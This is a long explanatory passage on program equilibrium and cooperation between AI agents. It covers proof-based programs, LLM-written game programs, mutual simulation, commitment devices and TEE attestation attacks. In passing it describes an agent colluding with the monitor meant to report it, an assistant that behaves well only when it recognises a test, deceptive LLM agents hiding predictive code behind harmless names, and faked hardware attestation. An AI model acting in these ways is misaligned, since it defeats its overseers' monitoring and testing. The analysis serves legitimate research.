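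With the length limit, a proof has to fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues therefore use a bounded form of the theorem, which Critch had proved earlier. Let M(k) be the statement that two programs with limit k both cooperate. Suppose the system can prove, for all k above some number, that M(k) is true if M(k) has a proof of at most k characters. Then there is a threshold above which M(k) always has such a proof. The proof fits because one general argument covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits needed to write k down, and a limit of a billion has only ten digits.

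Proving that two DupocBots form an equilibrium requires showing that they cooperate and that no other program does better, a division that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit. The first part follows from Löb's theorem. For the second, a player who switches to a program that defects faces defection and gets 1, and one who switches to a program that cooperates gets at most 3.

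This equilibrium holds under changes that defeat a copy-recognising program, such as adding a comment to the code or using a different programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system proves. Cooperation can also be probabilistic. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

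As written, the program would be impractically slow, because the number of texts it has to check grows exponentially with k. But the theorem holds whatever order the program checks them in, and Critch and colleagues note that if the first text is the proof of mutual cooperation, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. The players could therefore attach a proof to their programs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

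### Trusting programs that defect

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other program defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof fits into ten characters. With k = 1 billion, the limit is more than long enough for the proof, so CupodBot defects.

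When two CupodBots with a large k meet, both defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems kinder than DupocBot, as it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Löb's theorem applies as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there is a proof that both programs defect, both find it and defect, and by the theorem this means that such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues conclude from this that two organisations may stop cooperating once they let each other inspect how they work, if they had cooperated only because neither understood the other well enough to predict defection. They suggest that such organisations adopt rules like DupocBot's before allowing inspection.

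Even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues also describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They pose its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If DIMCID's sentence has a proof, DIMCID defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the sentence is true. Since having a proof would make the sentence true, Löb's theorem implies that it has one, whatever the other program does.

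### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other. The programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But the proof checker inside each program also uses the names of the actions, and nothing guaranteed that it would treat both alike.

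Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by specifying a proof system that treats the actions "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. It has the usual axioms of arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and one further axiom, which states that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1 without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

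Swapping the two actions everywhere in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns CupodBot into DupocBot. Applying the swap to a match between them therefore gives the same match with the players' places exchanged and each player's action reversed, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. With the payoffs above, the player who submitted CupodBot gets 0 and the other gets 5.

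### A machine-checked library

Because intuition is a poor guide, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The library has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. The team designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean rejects any invalid step, so readers don't have to trust the agents, though they still have to check that ten basic definitions express what the team intended.

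About 96,000 of the lines prove only that the system can verify its own proofs within a limited length. The bounded form of Löb's theorem depends on this. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof being verified. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is sufficient.

The library covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, counting each program's match with itself, and settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In one of these, a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot plays against DupocBot. The program finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols has failed. Whether such a short proof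 exists is tied to how many symbols the proof system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

Barasz and colleagues designed a more selective program, PrudentBot, because FairBot cooperates even with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when defecting would score higher. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version with a length limit, but whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on the same unsolved problem.

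No program can be the best choice against every opponent, because another player can always submit a program that cooperates with everyone except the users of one particular program.

### When the code is only partly visible

Agents will seldom see each other's complete code. An agent may only be able to query the other, or may know only that both run on the same company's models. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief* about the other instead of the other's code. A belief is a list of programs that the other might be, with a probability for each. A *transparency map*, chosen by the environment's designer, determines the belief that each program produces in its opponent.

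A program then applies its usual rule to every candidate on the list. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates with which it would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its *caution*. With a caution of 0.8, for example, DupocBot cooperates if it assigns at least 80% probability to programs it can prove would cooperate with it. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, because the actual opponent may be one of the candidates for which it has no such proof.

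Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information makes no difference to the equilibrium outcomes when both players have *undetectable deviations*. The theorem covers equilibria in which the players do not randomize over programs. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. Cooperation then fails because a player can switch to defection without changing the opponent's response. An assistant that behaves well whenever it recognises a test has such deviations, because testing it reveals nothing about what it does elsewhere.

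The experiments used eight programs: DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and four programs that decide by running their opponent against simple test programs. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator −1. For the matches that depend on the unsolved problem, the team assumed that the required short proofs do not exist.

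When the programs could see each other completely, the equilibria fell into three groups, with mutual cooperation occurring always, never, or with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations started from random mixes and ended in full cooperation. When the team added one program that defects only against DupocBot and another that defects only against CupodBot, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation.

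The team then varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They used behavioural information, which makes programs hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, and syntactic information, which makes programs hard to tell apart if their code is similar. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

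| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural information, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium abruptly appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled between programs and cooperated about 20% of the time. If the two programs are an AI agent and the monitor meant to report it, this cooperation is collusion, and the designer will want to keep transparency low.

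The exact thresholds mean little outside this library. Under the opposite assumption about the unsolved problem, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. A more serious limitation is that, at any transparency above zero, no two of the eight programs produced the same belief, so a defector could never look exactly like a cooperator. A player who can write any program will try to write a defector that does, and if both players succeed, the theorem about undetectable deviations applies.

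### Language models as programmers

People wrote the programs in most of this research. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to write them instead.

They first tested whether models understand such code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names. It got 84.2% when they replaced all names with random strings. The models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness.

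Accuracy of this order could support cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates if its model classifies the other as a conditional cooperator, and each classification is independently correct 88% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two conditional cooperators average about 2.87 each. A player who switches to defection is misclassified 12% of the time and averages only 1.48. But a self-interested player could keep rewriting its defecting program until it found a version that the model misclassifies. This would not work if the other player required a valid proof of cooperation.

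In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but collecting one of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponent where that would help. Each pair of agents played ten matches in a row. Between matches, each agent read its opponent's previous program and then rewrote its own. When a program ran, it also received the opponent's current code.

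Cooperative, deceptive and purely score-maximizing agents all scored best when paired with a cooperative agent. The deceptive and score-maximizing agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in the Coin Game and hide this behind harmless-sounding function names. In simulated evolution, the score-maximizing agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

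In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of the copy-recognising rule. Two independently written programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Programs can therefore recognise potential partners even when their text is not identical.

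It is less clear how much of this cooperation depends on reading code. In a repeated game, a program can reward and punish its opponent for earlier moves without reading its code. Tit for Tat, for example, does this by copying the opponent's last move. In the main experiment, the programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of Tit for Tat. A one-shot game would be a better test, because a program could base its move only on its opponent's code.

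### Proofs about neural networks

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights. In principle, a fixed set of weights is also a program, and anyone can prove what it does with a given input by writing out the calculation. That proof would cover only the one input, and for a model with 100 billion weights it would take roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token.

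DupocBot's cooperation depends on a single line of its code, which makes it cooperate whenever it finds a valid proof. Nothing in a language model's weights corresponds to that line. Training may make a model cooperate almost every time it receives a valid proof, but Löb's theorem requires a proof that it always does. That proof would also have to rule out hidden exceptions, such as an instruction to defect when a message has a particular signature. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that such questions are NP-complete even for simple networks, so probably no fast method works for all networks, though some may work for particular ones.

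Critch and colleagues see some reason to expect similar results for agents that do not reason by formal proof, if those agents can represent their own reasoning and the resources it uses. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on how models work internally will let agents draw conclusions about one another, but they say the gap between their small programs and language models is still open. For now, such evidence is closer to partial transparency than to proof.

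A more practical approach is to exchange small programs and keep the networks out of the decision. A language model can write and submit a program like DupocBot, and the other side then needs proofs only about that program. The program may consult a model, for example to estimate what a delivery is worth, as long as the model's answer cannot affect whether a valid proof leads to cooperation. AI agents can already write long formal proofs, as the Lean library demonstrates. The other side must still verify that the submitted program is the one that will run and that the model cannot act outside it.

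The players also have to define cooperation precisely enough for a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means returning one of two symbols. But if an agent is supposed to invest someone's savings honestly for several months, the players need a formal definition of honest investment before any program can look for a proof that the agent will do it.

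## When both agents simulate each other

Running a large neural network is far easier than proving what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues note that a completed run is a kind of proof of what a program does. So the obvious rule for two agents that have each other's code is for each to run the other and copy its action.

The rule works if only one agent follows it. If both do, each run starts another in an endless chain, and neither agent acts.

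### A program that sometimes acts without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop by adding one step at the start of the program:

```
ε-grounded program, given the other program's code X:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate, and stop
    run X with this program's code as its input
    do whatever X did
```

When two such programs meet, each run in the chain has probability ε of stopping, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost run cooperates, the run above it copies that, and so on up to the real program. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 3 each.

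A chain contains 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, made up of the real program and 19 simulations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld accepts that this back-and-forth is wasteful and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of it.

### Why defecting does not pay

Suppose one player submits a different program, which cooperates with probability p against the ε-grounded program. The ε-grounded program simulates this program on the same input it gets in the real game, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded program therefore cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

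With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and fresh random numbers in each run, the deviating player expects

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

Replacing q with ε + (1 − ε)p gives

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

The slope of this expression in p is 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)p, which is lowest at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff therefore rises all the way to p = 1, so the player does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 3. With ε = 0.05, a player who always defects gets only 1.2. But with ε = 0.4, a player can get slightly more than 3 by defecting about 17% of the time.

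The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. In that game, ε can be as high as 2/3.

The same note shows that the ε-grounded program and DupocBot cooperate, although the first simulates its opponent and the second searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Because the ε-grounded program copies its opponent's simulated move, it is easy to prove that it cooperates if DupocBot does. By Löb's theorem, DupocBot can then prove that the ε-grounded program cooperates. PrudentBot needs a slightly looser criterion, because the ε-grounded program has probability ε of cooperating even with an unconditional defector.

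Like FairBot, the ε-grounded program fails to exploit unconditional cooperators. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives a reason to hesitate before exploiting them. A strategic opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that meets the unconditional cooperator may then be in a simulation that the second program is running.

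### Repeated games and the folk theorem

The ε-grounded program closely resembles Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Acting without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round. Oesterheld proved that other strategies for two-player repeated games can be turned into programs in the same way, provided they depend only on the opponent's last move.

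This connection is useful because repetition greatly enlarges the set of equilibrium outcomes. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 1. The *folk theorem* covers games that are repeated without a known last round. If the players care enough about later rounds, every achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff is the outcome of some equilibrium. Each player sticks to the arrangement because the others would punish a deviation in later rounds.

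Mutual cooperation is one such outcome. In another, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, so the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because it would get 1 if it refused. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

The ε-grounded program achieves only part of this range because it has access to only one earlier move. It cannot, for example, follow the rule "defect forever once the other player has defected".

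### Three or more players

With three players, a program would naturally simulate both of the others. Each simulation starts two more, so when ε is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the program then finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05.

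Simulating just one of the other players, chosen at random, is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defection punishes everyone at once. It fails when the punishment has to target the right player, because a simulation in which the second player defects may not show whether that player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Each program finds the first number below ε, here the third, and treats the real game as round three of an imaginary repeated game. It works out what happened in round two by running all the programs, including itself, on the list without its first number, and does the same for round one without the first two numbers. A program whose list starts with 0.02 acts without simulating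 anything, so every simulation ends. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because its input does not show how many numbers were removed.

Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs run every duplicate, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though every run eventually ends. If they store each result and reuse it, the expected time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε.

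With this method, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for any number of players. The players have to agree on the list and on ε. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still finish, but they no longer play the same imaginary game. The programs must also be ready to punish anybody who uses private random numbers, since a simulation cannot show what those numbers will be in reality. This rule would be awkward for the partners with the password, because they would have to choose it with the shared list, and everyone could then predict it.

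### Without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, each simulates a different history, and two programs may then fail to coordinate on punishing a deviation. *Dicey Games* (2026) gives an example of how much a team can lose without shared randomness. Two teammates and an opponent each name one of two actions, and the team wins only if all three match. If the opponent knows how the teammates randomize, the team wins at most a quarter of the time when they randomize separately, but half the time when they share a coin toss that the opponent cannot see.

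Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. With shared randomness, full cooperation is an equilibrium, because if one pirate defects, the other two see the same defection and both hire a lawyer.

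Now suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two each detect this in their own simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other. Even if they hire a lawyer whenever they detect it, they both do so only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 9 when both hire a lawyer and averages 13 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 10.75. If the other two punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66, which is more than the 10 from cooperating.

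Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, these pirates cannot sustain full cooperation using programs that learn about each other only through simulation. The result does not cover programs that punish by running forever. Private randomness is enough for a folk theorem when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because two punishments then do the same average damage whether or not they happen together.

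The players can sometimes do better with different kinds of program. In one two-player game, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, which doubles it to $6. The second can keep everything or return $4. Suppose the second player's program never simulates anything and keeps everything with probability g. If the first player's program runs it once and sends the money only if it returns the $4, the second player expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars. This reaches $2.25 at g = 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning the $4. If the first player's program runs it twice and requires it to return the $4 both times, the second player expects (1 − g)²(2 + 4g) dollars, which is below $2 whenever g is above 0. It is still an open question exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

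### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) replace the separate simulations with a single simulation that all the agents watch before they act.

One layer of simulation is not enough. If two agents watch copies of themselves play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the copies have nothing to watch, the agents that saw a simulation know that they are real. Nothing they do can influence the other agent any more, so they defect. The copies therefore have to be able to watch a simulation too, which Kovarik and colleagues arrange as follows:

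1. A device holds the code of both agents. With probability 1 − p it refuses to simulate, and the agents must act at once.
2. With probability p it first runs a copy of the whole situation, including the agents and the device. The copied device follows the same rule.
3. When a simulation ends, the agents one level up see what happened in it and in all the simulations inside it. Then they act.
4. Only the actions of the real agents determine the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

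Suppose the device simulates, the copied device also simulates, and the next one does not. The agents at the deepest level act first, without seeing any results. The agents one level up see the result and then act. The real agents act last, after seeing both results.

Both agents can now follow a *grim trigger* rule, under which they cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p, in which case defecting earns it 5. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff will be 1. Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is an equilibrium if p is at least 1/2. At p = 0.99, defecting is worth 1.04.

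### Why the folk theorem carries over

Kovarik and colleagues prove that joint simulation is *strategically equivalent* to an infinitely repeated game, meaning every combination of strategies gives the players the same expected payoffs in both. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to list the rounds of joint simulation in the order the agents act, from the deepest simulation to the real game. In each round, the agents know everything that happened in earlier rounds but not whether another will follow. This is exactly a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round and in which only the last round's payoffs count.

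The second step compares this with a repeated game in which every round's payoff counts. That game reaches round k with probability p^(k−1). Multiplying its payoffs by 1 − p turns totals into averages and gives round k a weight of p^(k−1)(1 − p). Round k has the same weight when only the last round's payoff counts, because p^(k−1)(1 − p) is also the probability that round k is the last.

The folk theorem therefore applies to joint simulation with any number of players when p is high enough. Its bad equilibria also carry over. For example, one agent could use grim trigger to force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues still expect the players to usually gain, because each has to agree to use the device and would refuse if it expected to do worse with the device than without it.

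### What an agent should believe about its level

An agent that has seen m simulations below it does not know how many levels are above it. The device produces at least m simulations with probability p^m, and exactly m + n with probability p^(m+n)(1 − p). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the agent is n levels below reality, which is p^n(1 − p) regardless of m. At p = 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of being real, a 9% chance of being one level down, and an 8.1% chance of being two levels down.

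Philosophers disagree about similar cases, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake somebody once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase the memory of the first waking. Some say the person should put the chance of heads at 1/2 on waking, and others say 1/3. The dispute arises because the same person may face the same situation twice without knowing it, like the driver at the motorway exits. In joint simulation, an agent sees m simulations at exactly one level, so no decision occurs twice, and the main rules for forming such beliefs give the same answer. The dispute would return if the agents had to consent to each simulation before it started, since they would then decide before seeing anything that distinguishes their level.

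### When the conditions fail

The agents must be unable to tell reality from simulation. As with one-sided tests, an unmistakable sign that it is real, such as Bobble's signed message, lets an agent defect safely at any value of p. A high p does protect against weaker clues. In the example, defecting is worthwhile only if the agent thinks it is more likely than not to be real. At p = 0.99, it starts with a 1% probability of being real, so it would need a clue more than 99 times as likely in reality as in a simulation.

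Kovarik and colleagues argue that indistinguishable simulations are possible in principle, because an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a computer can reproduce. How hard this is depends on the task. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does, and they authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that receives only the amounts from the nested simulations and returns a number. Unless Cecile's computer has a security flaw, neither program can distinguish the real run from a simulated one. If the agents instead had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

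The simulated agents must also act as the real ones would, and small errors add up over a long chain of simulations. Suppose two ε-grounded programs play each other, and each simulation has a 1% chance of showing defection where the program would have cooperated. A real program then cooperates with probability ε/(1 − 0.99(1 − ε)). This probability is about 98% for ε = 0.3, 84% for ε = 0.05 and only 50% for ε = 0.01. Players who expect errors should therefore avoid a very small ε.

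Finally, the number of levels has to be uncertain. Suppose the device never runs more than three simulations, and the agents know this. An agent that has seen three knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent that has seen two knows that any agents above it will defect whatever it does, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at every level below. Every computer has some limit, so the agents must not know what it is. In games that have several equilibria even when played once, a known limit is less of a problem, because the players can reward good behaviour by choosing a better equilibrium in the last round.

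### How joint simulation differs from real repetition

The two situations are equivalent in expected payoffs but differ in other ways. In a real repeated game, an early defection benefits the defector and harms its partner. In a simulation it does neither, and matters only as information for the agents at the levels above. Repetition also requires a continuing relationship, whereas joint simulation can support cooperation between agents that will meet only once.

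Agents that simulate each other also have a different reason to cooperate from players in a repeated game, who know that the present round is real and cooperate because of what will follow. The agents cooperate because the present round may be a simulation. If both learn that it is real, they stop cooperating, whereas long-term trading partners already know their rounds are real and cooperate anyway.

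The risk from accidental defection also differs. With p = 0.9, a repeated game lasts ten rounds on average, so one accidental defection usually affects a small part of the players' earnings. In joint simulation, an accidental defection by a real agent determines the entire payoff.

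## How a commitment is made credible

Program equilibrium and joint simulation both assume that the code an agent reads or simulates is the code that will run. The code's owner could gain by showing the other side DupocBot and then running a program that defects. If the other side suspects this, it has no reason to cooperate.

### Fixing a value, an action or a rule

The word "commitment" has three meanings here. A cryptographic commitment, such as the hash in the telephone coin toss, fixes a value. A strategic commitment fixes an action, as when the supplier binds itself to the good grade. A conditional commitment, such as DupocBot, fixes a rule for responding to the other player's rule.

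*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an agent can commit to a single action just by changing its own options or incentives, but a conditional commitment has to bind it to a more complex pattern of behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only a conditional commitment helps. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 about players who gain by binding themselves to a conditional choice, including a threat.

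Rules that respond to the other player's action can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each rule respond to the other player's rule instead of their action. Each shop's advertisement would then have to set a price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

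### The commitment folk theorem

In this theory, a *commitment device* determines its owner's action based on which device the opponent chooses. Both players choose their devices at the same time. A set of devices is *voluntary* if each player can also play any action without committing, and the other player's device cannot depend on which action that is.

For every two-player game with a finite number of actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a voluntary set of devices. With these devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any combination of expected payoffs that a joint lottery over the outcomes could give them, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The folk theorem gives essentially the same range for repeated games, but here the players meet only once.

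In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two simple commitment devices are enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets a payoff of 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or defects without a lawyer, gets 1, and one who cooperates without a lawyer gets 0, so neither can gain by switching.

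Other games are harder because no single outcome is good for both players. In the following game, they would ideally take turns.

| | Fight | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Give way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If each player independently fights with probability q, each expects 2q² + 10q(1 − q), which is never more than 3.125. They could get 5 each by tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way. The devices in the proof let them do this without an outsider to toss the coin:

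1. Each player submits a proposed lottery over the outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. If the two proposals are identical, the sum of the random numbers, without its whole part, determines which outcome the lottery selects.
3. If the proposals differ, or a player declines to commit, both players take their fallback actions.

Neither player can bias the lottery, because if one number is uniformly random, so is the fractional part of the sum, whatever the other player submits. Each player also chooses a fallback that holds the other to its minimax payoff, here 2, so neither gains by proposing a different lottery.

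The players must not see each other's numbers before choosing their own. For a conditional commitment based on a coin toss, Kalai and colleagues suggest using sealed envelopes or a cryptographic commitment, in which each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only that player knows which, and can prove it later by revealing the factors.

Kalai and colleagues treat their devices as mathematical objects and leave open how to build them. The other player must also be able to see the device. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that delegating a decision in secret cannot really change the equilibrium.

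### What reading the code leaves open

People already use commitment devices such as contracts and reputations. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which proposes that agents commit to forget information, notes that contracts do not cover every case and are expensive to enforce, and that reputation works only with patient players and accurate monitoring. Program equilibrium can also fail, because an owner can modify code after an inspection or let the other side inspect only part of it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

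Even if the inspected code is the code that runs, its owner may be able to act without using it. Suppose Bobble shows Alice an honest assistant and runs exactly that program. A Bobble employee who knows the account password can still take her money. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar problem with agents that make themselves readable. Checking that such an agent has not already changed something in its surroundings would take substantial resources.

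One solution is to make the inspected program the only way to act. The program can itself generate the secret key for Alice's account and never release it, so nobody else can sign a transfer. This works for money held under a key, but not for a promise such as not talking to a competitor, because Bobble can always find another way to talk.

### Remote attestation

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps its contents secret from the machine's owner. *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware of which code is running there. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes the standard procedure, which for Alice would work as follows:

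1. Bobble loads the assistant into the TEE, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software.
2. The hardware puts the fingerprint and details of the machine's state into a report, and signs it with an attestation key derived from a secret in the machine.
3. Alice checks the signature using certificates from the processor's manufacturer, which show that the key belongs to a genuine machine.
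4. She compares the fingerprint with that of the code she inspected.

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an attestation report from an Intel processor with one from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole attestation chain is verified, and the connection between the two chips is encrypted.

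Alice thus learns which program started on which kind of hardware. She has to trust the manufacturers but, in theory, not Bobble. The fingerprint describes the software only at launch, so the agent could still change later. Alice also still has to work out from the code whether the program is honest.

Bobble can also turn the machine off. A TEE can therefore support a promise not to do something, such as not sending the money elsewhere, but it cannot guarantee that the assistant will return the money on time. Allen and colleagues list availability as a strength of blockchains, which keep running even if some participants drop out. However, blockchains do not by themselves keep anything confidential.

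### Attacks on server TEEs

Three attacks published in late 2025 (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) use a small circuit board called an interposer. The attacker inserts it between a memory module and its slot and can then watch or alter the traffic between the processor and the memory.

TEE.fail works because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated data without decrypting it. According to Sakurai, an older version of Intel's technology for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

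In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team used the interposer to steal an Intel attestation key while the processor signed a single report. To sign, the processor fills a table with precomputed values and then looks up entries that depend on a secret number. The team recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the processor filled the table, then matched the later lookups against these records. This revealed the secret number piece by piece, which gave them the key.

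The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any program on any computer, without running a TEE. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run a language-model application with no protection while passing the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. Bobble could likewise show Alice a valid attestation for the honest assistant while running the one that steals.

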